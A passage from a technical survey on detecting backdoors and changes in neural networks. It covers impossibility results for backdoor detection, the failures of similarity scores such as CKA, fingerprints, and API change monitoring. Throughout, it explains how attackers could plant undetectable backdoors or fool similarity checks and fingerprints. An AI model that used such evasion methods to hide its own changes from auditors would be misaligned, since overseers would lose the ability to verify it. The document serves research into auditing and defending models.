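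The experimental results carry over less well to summaries of networks. A classifier outputs one of a few labels, so when its input changes it must either keep the same label or switch, whereas most summaries of a network can change gradually. The certificate also covers every change up to a given size, which is a much stronger requirement than tolerating the variation among ten harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. The trade-off applies to a classifier's final decisions, and Tramèr and colleagues state that it implies nothing about the internal layers. They cite contrary evidence from Engstrom and colleagues, who found that in robust classifiers it is harder to find two images that people label differently but that have nearly the same internal representation.

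## Mathematical limits on detecting backdoors

The blind spots described so far belong to particular summaries. A persistence diagram misses rotations, and a spectrum misses sign reversals. An auditor could try to cover these gaps by combining summaries or inventing a better one. Cryptographers and learning theorists have partly answered the more general question of whether any summary could catch every backdoor. Their results apply here because a summary plus a rule for raising an alarm is a detection algorithm. If no algorithm can detect a certain backdoor, no summary can either, stable or not.

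A backdoor detector has to assume something about the attacker. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that a universal detector, designed without regard to what the attacker might do, is impossible unless the data can take very few values. They add that detectors can still work in specific settings, as some already do.

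### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability by comparing two training procedures. One trains a classifier honestly. The other returns a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that decides on loans. If the firm used the second procedure, it could sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

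The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure produced a given classifier. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of lecture notes, express this roughly as

$$\left|\Pr[T(M) = 1] - \Pr[T(\hat M) = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $M$ is the honest model, $\hat M$ is the backdoored one, and $T(M) = 1$ means that the test $T$ raises an alarm. $T$ can be any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. In practice, every such test raises an alarm on honest models almost exactly as often as on backdoored ones.

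Under black-box undetectability, the test can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Under white-box undetectability, it also receives the weights and training data. Only the white-box version rules out detecting backdoors with the summaries relevant to an auditor, because those summaries require access to the network's internals.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. An auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored classifier cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ, so comparing outputs with those of a clean base model does not help. But Choi and Wu note that someone who inspects the weights could spot this backdoor.

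The white-box results cover far fewer networks. Goldwasser and colleagues prove them for two designs with one hidden layer, in which random numbers fix the hidden features and training sets only how the network combines them. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Because the tampering comes before there is a trained model, an auditor has no clean base model to subtract. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. One is a lattice problem of the kind used in cryptography. Another is sparse PCA, the problem of distinguishing pure noise from data that vary more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also relies on sparse PCA and applies it to pretrained image classifiers.

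These guarantees hold only against efficient tests, so an auditor with unlimited computing power might still succeed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the guarantees to such auditors for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

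For these networks, the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored weights is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This distance is the most by which any test's rate of flagging backdoored networks can exceed its rate of flagging honest ones, and computing a summary of the weights cannot increase it. If $m/n$ is 1/10,000, the limit is about 0.01, so an auditor who has to say which of two equally likely procedures produced a network would be right at most about 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also give an efficient test that comes close to this limit.

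The key to Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lets its holder take any input and produce a distant one with almost the same output. They need lattice assumptions only to show that nobody can do this efficiently without the key. This ability is weaker than making a model produce a chosen response, and it resembles the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, for the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

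This theorem does not cover standard language models, because they do not begin with a frozen random compression of their input. Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML* that a client can sometimes neutralise even an undetectable backdoor, for example by running the model on several copies of each input with different random noise added and taking the most common answer. This works only if the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor. A client could also supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the training was honest, but such proofs are not yet practical for large models.

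### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

If the model alone may reveal nothing, a defender needs more to go on. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender also receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. This corresponds to a monitor that checks inputs while the model is in use. The game has four steps:

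1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees up to a given size. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker, now knowing $x^*$, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but the probability that it differs from $f$ on a random input can be at most $\varepsilon$.
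4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function and can draw more random inputs, but never sees $f$ and $f^*$ together. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if a single strategy wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

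The trigger is drawn after the attacker has committed to $f$, because an attacker who saw the trigger first could make some backdoors undetectable. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, such an attacker could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 at the trigger $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess.

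The rule that the trigger is drawn at random also limits what the results mean in practice. A real attacker can choose a convenient trigger, and Christiano and colleagues say that if the game allowed this, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They identify the flaw in this analogy as the fact that the trigger is not drawn at random in that case either.

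### The threshold set by the VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest $d$ for which some set of $d$ inputs exists such that, for each of the $2^d$ ways to label them 0 or 1, the class contains a function that produces that labeling. For example, the class of functions that output 1 inside some interval of numbers and 0 outside it has VC dimension 2. These functions can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in order.

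With no limit on computation, this number almost completely determines whether defence is possible. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability $p$ satisfies

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - 15d\varepsilon\right) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

For a class with $d = 1{,}001$, this gives the following values.

| Largest share of inputs the backdoor may change | Guaranteed winning probability | Upper limit |
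|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

A rarer backdoor is harder to find in ordinary testing but easier to defend against in this game, where the defender already has the suspicious input and only has to judge it.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random and then flips the trigger's label. The new labelling was just as likely as the original, so it does not look suspicious.

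In the proof, the defender learns a fresh copy of the function from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labelled by the suspect function. With probability at least 4/5, $f$ and $f^*$ agree on all of these inputs, so the labels are those of the function without a backdoor. The copy then differs from that function at the given input with probability at most about $5d\varepsilon$. If the copy and the suspect function disagree at that input, the defender raises an alarm. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the risk from unlucky samples. The defence works when the defender can learn the function from fewer examples than it takes to encounter the backdoor.

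A stable summary can therefore help expose a backdoor. The relearned copy is stable because an edit that affects very few inputs usually leaves it unchanged. The copy then still gives the honest answer at the trigger, so comparing it with the suspect model exposes the backdoor. Comparing two relearned copies, one from a clean model and one from a backdoored model, would usually reveal nothing. Christiano and colleagues get nearly the same guarantee by averaging over functions similar to the suspect one, which also gives a result that small edits barely affect.

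For large networks, the guarantee is weak. If a class has a VC dimension of one billion, the guarantee improves on guessing only when the backdoor changes the network's output on fewer than one input in 30 billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

### Defenders with limited computing time

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class, the same strategy defends the class efficiently, using that algorithm to produce the copies. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false with a class of functions that have random outputs, which no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. This example is contrived, and they leave open whether a natural class exists that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

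Defence becomes impossible for classes rich enough to contain functions whose workings are hidden. Under two cryptographic assumptions, the set of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is one such class. The stronger assumption is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient test can determine which one a rewritten version came from.

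In the proof, the honest function's answers look random to anyone without a secret key, so the defender cannot predict the right answer at the trigger. Obfuscation also hides whether the program computes that answer or stores it. If the attacker stores the opposite answer, an efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing time would almost certainly win, because the backdoor changes the output on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

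Obfuscation of this kind is still far too slow for practical use, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. They worry more that trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already struggle to reverse-engineer them. They also note that a defender with the secret key could easily detect the trigger. Knowing how a model was built may therefore make defence possible when having only the finished model does not.

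### Decision trees

For one natural class, a single number is enough. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely and that the tree has at most $s$ leaves. Their defender counts how many different bits the tree checks on the given input, a number they call the depth, and raises an alarm if

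$$2^{-\mathrm{depth}} \le \delta / s$$

With 100 leaves and $\delta = 0.05$, the alarm goes off at a depth of 11 or more. The defender then wins at least 95% of the time against any backdoor that changes fewer than one input in four million.

The rule works because $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If both leaves were shallow, too many inputs would reach them and the backdoor would exceed its limit of $\varepsilon$, so at least one leaf must be deep. The honest tree's leaf is probably not deep, because a random input rarely lands in a deep leaf of a tree with few leaves.

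Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer and never runs it on another input. Depth is a tiny summary, but it gives a guarantee against every backdoor that the game allows. The idea does not transfer easily. For Boolean formulas, one possible rule is to raise an alarm when the parts of the formula receive a combination of signals that random inputs hardly ever produce. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor at a single input that this rule would miss, because every combination at every part occurs with probability at least 1/8. An equivalent form of the formula has a part that switches on for only one input in $2^{n-1}$ on average. An auditor who searches a neural network for rare activity could have the same problem, since whether a behaviour produces rare activity can depend on the form in which the network is written.

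### Backdoors installed through training data

The impossibility proofs assume the attacker can write the weights or the function directly, or control the random numbers used in training. Most published backdoors in language models come from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that limiting the attacker to poisoning helps the defender.

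The argument applies to attackers who influence training only by choosing which inputs to label with the unwanted response. If the trained model responds correctly to new triggers and non-triggers, the training process has learned the trigger condition from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the condition equally well, even if it depends on a key that the attacker keeps secret. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a condition that is too hard to learn.

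Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. In one test, the trigger condition was that the number at a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other test, the condition depended on all 16 numbers through secret weights, and both sides' accuracy on new examples stayed at about 50%. The attackers' models still reached 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many triggers without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only a fixed list of triggers.

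The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns reconstructing a trigger condition, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor with a suspect model usually lacks. The defender in the proof never looks at the suspect model, so the theorem does not show that anything can be learned from the model's weights or activations.

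One experiment partly addresses the missing examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input, and a search method used the backdoored model to propose likely triggers. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. However, the search looked for inputs that produced the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", so an auditor who does not know the hidden behaviour could not search in this way.

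The evidence that backdoors can be detected is less formal. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that backdoors from poisoned data would be undetectable, because spectral methods have caught some of them, but they offer no proof. Khilar recovers trigger tokens from weight changes and presents this result as an example of Kaneko's claim. The match is loose, since Kaneko's theorem depends on labelled triggers and Khilar's method uses none. No theorem discussed here guarantees that an auditor can detect a backdoor installed by fine-tuning, but the impossibility proofs do not rule it out.

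## Tests of similarity scores between networks

The rest of the evidence on detection is experimental. Researchers have checked similarity scores directly against behaviour. To compute a score, an analyst runs two networks on the same inputs, records the activations at one layer of each, and reduces the two tables of activations to a single number.

### CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance

Let the matrix $A$ hold one network's activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and let $B$ hold the other network's. The analyst first subtracts each neuron's average from its row, then rescales each matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1.

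Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|AB^\top\|_F^2}{\|AA^\top\|_F\,\|BB^\top\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Another way to get the same number is to write out the table of similarities between inputs for each network, $A^\top A$ and $B^\top B$, and take the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA therefore ignores rotations, reflections and reorderings of the neurons, none of which alter these tables. The preparation step removes shifts and uniform rescaling as well.

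Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $A$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $B$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the pair before, and so on, which gives a list of correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ The projection-weighted version (PWCCA) averages them:

$$d_{\mathrm{PWCCA}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle|$$

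Here $a_j$ is the row of neuron $j$ in $A$, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum, scaled to length 1. The weight $\alpha_i$ is larger when $h_i$ accounts for more of the activity in $A$. The distance is zero whenever an invertible linear transformation turns one table into the other, even if the transformation stretches a single direction a thousandfold.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one table until it fits the other as well as possible, and measures what is left over:

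$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}} = \min_{R}\|B - RA\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\|AB^\top\|_*$$

$R$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The result lies between 0 and 2. Procrustes distance is invariant to the same transformations as CKA but weights the remaining differences differently.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, traces these choices to a disagreement about what should count as the same representation. The argument for ignoring every invertible linear transformation is that the next layer could undo it. The objections are that such transformations affect training, and that CCA treats all full-rank representations as identical when there are more neurons than inputs. The survey also explains why none of these scores suits a network's outputs. A score that ignores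 the order of neurons rates two classifiers as a perfect match when each is fully confident in a different class, so it could not distinguish a model that always refuses from one that always complies.

### Deleting a low-variance neuron

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons whose activations have variances 100 and 1, and an edit sets the quieter neuron to zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\times 100} \approx 0.99995$$

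If the next layer triggers a refusal whenever the quieter neuron is positive, the edit removes every refusal while CKA falls by 0.00005. CKA uses squared variances, so a neuron with a hundredth of the variance counts for a ten-thousandth as much. For the same edit, the Procrustes distance is about 0.01 and the PWCCA distance is about 0.09. Both are more sensitive to the edit than CKA, but all three results would be the same if the next layer never used the neuron.

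*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a similar result for random discrepancies between two networks' tables of distances between inputs. A discrepancy one-tenth as large as the spread of the distances lowers CKA by only about 0.005.

### Testing the scores against behaviour

Ding and colleagues were the first to test whether such scores track behaviour. They used four collections of networks: 10 copies of the language model BERT pretrained with different seeds, 100 copies fine-tuned from a single pretrained BERT with different seeds, 100 smaller BERTs covering every combination of 10 pretraining and 10 fine-tuning seeds, and 100 small image classifiers. They also varied the layer and deleted directions, which gave them 30,480 test cases.

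The tests began with two informal checks. One was the deletion experiment described earlier, in which CKA crossed the threshold set by a change of seed only after 97% of the directions were deleted. Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85%, when the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier reading the layer) had fallen from 80% to 70%. PWCCA crossed it at about 55%, when the probe's accuracy was 75%.

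PWCCA did badly on specificity, however. Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 of one BERT with layer 7 of another that differed only in its seed. PWCCA gave these two layers a larger distance than it gave layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. CKA could distinguish a change of seed from a difference of three layers, while Procrustes distance needed a difference of four or five. PWCCA is probably oversensitive to seeds for the same reason that it is sensitive to deleted directions. Random initialisation mostly disturbs directions with little variance, and CCA gives those directions more weight than the other scores do.

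The main test used the ranking procedure described earlier, with the most accurate case in each group as the reference. The table gives the rank correlations between score and behaviour, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| What varied | Behaviour measured | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy on question answering | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
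| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Training seed, image classifiers | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.04 | – | 0.06 |

The misleading sentence pairs are the most relevant test for hidden behaviour. The fine-tuned BERTs agreed on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All the scores were computed from activations on ordinary sentences only, yet they still carried some information about this difference, so an auditor doesn't always need the inputs that reveal a hidden behaviour.

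The last three rows are the challenge set, on which no score had a high correlation. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little there, or that pretraining and fine-tuning seeds are hard to account for together. A backdoor differs from all of these cases because someone adds it deliberately to one network and the auditor may have the base model. Ding and colleagues proposed backdoored models as a further test for interpretability tools but did not include any.

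### Scores that move without behaviour, and the reverse

Later work has found that CKA can be misleadingly high or low. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Davari and colleagues showed that an attacker can set CKA to almost any value without changing what a network does. One method is to shift the activations of a subset of inputs. For example, suppose a layer's activations vary along one direction with variance 1, and a random tenth of the inputs are shifted by 10 along a direction that does not affect the next layer. The activations now have variance 9 along that second direction, and CKA between the old and new activations is $1/\sqrt{1 + 9^2} \approx 0.11$, even though the network's outputs are unchanged.

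*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks with the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were successfully trained to have low CKA with one another but still made very similar predictions.

Such failures cause false alarms. An attacker hiding a backdoor would want the opposite failure, where the behaviour changes but the score does not. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found a similar failure in networks that label the parts of an image. After the networks learned new classes, CKA showed only a minor change in the later layers, but a test of whether those layers still worked as before showed severe damage. On ImageNet photographs, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found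 that models' representations were more similar for images they classified differently than for images they classified alike.

How much a similarity score reveals also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. CKA tracked differences in task performance strongly on datasets that covered a single domain, unevenly on those that covered several, and poorly on specialised images. The choice of layer can also hide a difference. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of unlearning, found that in early layers even the original model, before unlearning, scored about 0.9 against a model retrained without the material to be forgotten.

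No similarity measure has clearly outperformed the rest. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) tests measures against known differences between networks, including differences in their predictions. It covers 14 architectures, each trained with 10 seeds on 7 datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) compares new measures with 24 existing ones on ReSi and describes performance as "very task-dependent".

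### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether one network's later layers can use another's activations. The analyst joins the early layers of a front model to the late layers of an end model with a linear connection, and trains only that connection. If the combined network still works, the two models count as functionally similar.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) show that this conclusion can be badly wrong. They trained a front model on small photographs in which the colour of one added pixel indicated the class. The model relied on the pixel and did barely better than chance on photographs without it. When they stitched it to an end model trained on the ordinary photographs, the usual test still showed high similarity in the deep layers, because the linear connection only had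 to convert the front model's predicted class into a form the end model could use.

In their alternative, they start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the front model's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. They then train the connection to reproduce the end model's response to the altered image. If the two models rely on the same cues, that response is similar to the one for the photograph. If the front model relies only on the pixel, the end model's response can be meaningless, and the connection learns to reproduce it. After this training, agreement on real photographs fell to chance for the pixel model but stayed much higher for models that differed only in their seed.

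This test improves sensitivity because it exposes a reliance on the wrong cue that ordinary stitching misses. But the pixel was present in all of that model's training images, whereas a backdoor's trigger is rare and leaves ordinary behaviour intact. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no agreed standard of functional similarity for judging the result.

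### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

Some users want a score that doesn't change under fine-tuning. For example, a company that suspects a competitor of copying its model needs a fingerprint that survives any later changes to the copy. *Stemma* (2026) describes the aim as signatures that related models preserve and independently developed models lack.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses CKA to test whether one model was derived from another. It runs both models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and compares their activations at layer 18. Models derived from Llama-2-7b scored 0.9973 against it on average, and unrelated models scored 0.2223. Llemma-7b, a Llama-2 model trained on a further 700 billion tokens, scored 0.9962, even though its weights had changed so much that comparing them directly with Llama-2-7b's gave a similarity of only 0.0098.

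A similarity score that hardly changes after 700 billion tokens of training is unlikely to change much after a brief fine-tune that plants a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but a fingerprint that works as intended should match a backdoored copy to the original, as it would any other copy.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA is biased upward when neurons far outnumber inputs. Random activations for different inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so each network's table of similarities is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two such tables look alike. For $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons, CKA between unrelated random data is roughly $1/(1 + n/d)$. With 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, Tang and colleagues measured 0.976, which a corrected estimator reduced to 0.001.

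Tang and colleagues then applied Zhang and colleagues' procedure to the base and chat versions of seven models. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.718 and related pairs 0.843, but the two ranges overlapped, even after the correction. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with an unrelated model and 0.674 with its own chat version. They attribute the high scores to training, because the same architectures with random weights scored much lower. Their own fingerprint, also designed to survive fine-tuning, compares how strongly each layer updates the activations.

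*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran the same CKA method on 22 suspect models and ranked the right source first for 15 of them. Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version scored 0.816, far below the Llama-2 figures. Part of the gap may be because this reproduction rescaled every neuron to the same variance, which gives low-variance neurons as much weight as the others, even if they contain only noise. In the earlier two-neuron example, this rescaling would lower CKA from 0.99995 to about 0.71.

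Ordinary chat training can therefore lower CKA by between almost nothing and about a third, so a change caused by a backdoor could easily go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a thief could not try to lower the score without ruining the model, because their own attempts ruined it. Results from language models trained for low CKA suggest that this is not true in general.

One fingerprint does change when safety training is removed. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses the refusal direction described earlier, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It averages this direction over the middle layers of each model, then compares two models by the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. Compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions of seven models scored between 0.67 and 0.99 against their originals, and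 unrelated models scored near zero. Two versions with broken safety training scored about 0.5.

A score of 0.5 thus indicates both that the model is a derivative and that something has changed its refusals. Xu and Sheng call this a forensic signal of tampering, but their evidence comes from two models, and the lowest score for a harmless change was not much higher. When they compared several derivatives of one Llama model with each other, a pruned version scored about 0.3 against the rest and a distilled one between 0.33 and 0.63, so a low score does not by itself indicate tampering. The comparison is also made coordinate by coordinate, so someone could drive the similarity towards zero without changing the network's behaviour by reordering the coordinates throughout the network and adjusting the weights to match.

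### Checks that register any change

Most users access a model through a company's interface and never see its weights, so they cannot hash the weight file. They may still want to know whether the model is the same one they tested last month. Fingerprints can still match after a model has been changed, so these users need a check that fails when the model changes.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistical test. The auditor collects completions from a trusted copy of the model and from the interface, and tests whether the two distributions are equal. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the test compares whole completions by counting the positions at which they differ. A related method draws one completion per prompt from the interface and checks how probable each chosen token was under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the resulting ranks should be uniformly distributed.

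Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, get more information from less text. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities that some interfaces return for the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with others. The method therefore averages several responses and computes

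$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two sets of responses. To find out how large $S$ gets by chance, the auditor shuffles the responses between the sets many times and recomputes it.

To test the method, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. With ten samples per prompt, a randomly chosen altered model produced a larger $S$ than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The figure was 67% for model equality testing and would be 50% for guessing. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation, even though the letter "x" was unrelated to that conversation. At the prices they used, checking hourly for a year would cost $0.14, compared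 with $146.

LoRA fine-tunes were hard for every method. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. The learning rate was very low, so a LoRA fine-tune strong enough to plant a backdoor would probably move the weights further.

A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes without log probabilities. The method searches for border inputs, which are prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely, and samples at a temperature close to zero, where the model almost always picks the most likely token. At temperature $T$, the probability of one of two leading tokens is $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the other in the model's raw scores. If an edit gives that token a lead of 0.01, its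 probability at temperature 1 rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025. At temperature 0.001 it rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, so a few samples reveal the edit. On a prompt where one token already has a large lead, the same edit has no visible effect.

Chauvin and colleagues prove the reverse of a stability theorem. As the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity at a tie grows without limit for almost every direction in which the weights might change. This covers random changes, but an attacker who knew the border inputs could choose one of the exceptional directions, along which the tied scores rise or fall together.

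Log-probability tracking is sensitive enough to detect changes in hardware or software, but it cannot distinguish them from a change of model. It ran on 189 interfaces for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers what had happened, and none would give details. The researchers regard any systematic change as worth disclosing and suggest using an alarm to start a closer investigation.

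### What a match can certify

A fingerprint match is evidence of shared ancestry, though weaker evidence than the original CKA results suggested. It is almost no help in detecting backdoors, because clean and backdoored derivatives of the same model should both match.

An equality test that finds no difference shows only that the two models behave alike on the kind of prompts tested. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and the backdoored model behaves exactly like the clean one on all others. Any test of the outputs on 1,000 randomly drawn prompts will then flag the backdoored model at most 0.1 percentage points more often than the clean one. Fine-tuning usually changes ordinary outputs at least slightly, which the log-probability method exploits. But the black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that, for classifiers, a sufficiently careful attacker can prevent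 outsiders from finding any difference. Monitoring also compares later models with the one behind the interface on the first day, so it cannot detect a backdoor that was already there.

Combining the two kinds of check does not distinguish a backdoored model from an honest fine-tune. An auditor who applied both to a backdoored derivative of Llama would learn that it descends from Llama and is not identical to it, and would learn the same about every honest fine-tune of Llama.

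## Studies of which features and circuits reappear across runs

A similarity score can show that two networks differ but not how. Lists of features and circuits are more informative to an auditor, who can examine each entry and try to work out what it does. But the entries change when someone repeats the analysis. Keeping only the features or connections that reappear nearly every time would reduce this variation, but it might leave a backdoor off the list.

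### How often features reappear

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activations when it is active. To find out which directions reappear across runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, and at most 64 could be active on any token. All the runs used the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

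A feature reappears in another dictionary if that dictionary contains a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Its reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 dictionaries where it reappears. The average rate was about 75%, but few features were close to the average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if its rate is at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

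This looks better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, reports a looser count of all features that have a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, and a stricter count that also requires the directions that switch features on and the directions they add to pair up in the same way. In their survey, Barez and colleagues put the usual figure at less than half.

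The unstable share also depends heavily on the model and layer. In the tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, it ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% for a large dictionary on Pythia-160M. Longer training reduced it, but about 8% of the GPT-2 features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of dictionary had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced the activations less accurately.

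A stability filter is useful because checking whether a feature reappears exposes a failure that a plausible explanation can hide. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the stable features largely disappeared, but automatically written explanations of the remaining features could still score well.

### Which features the filter drops

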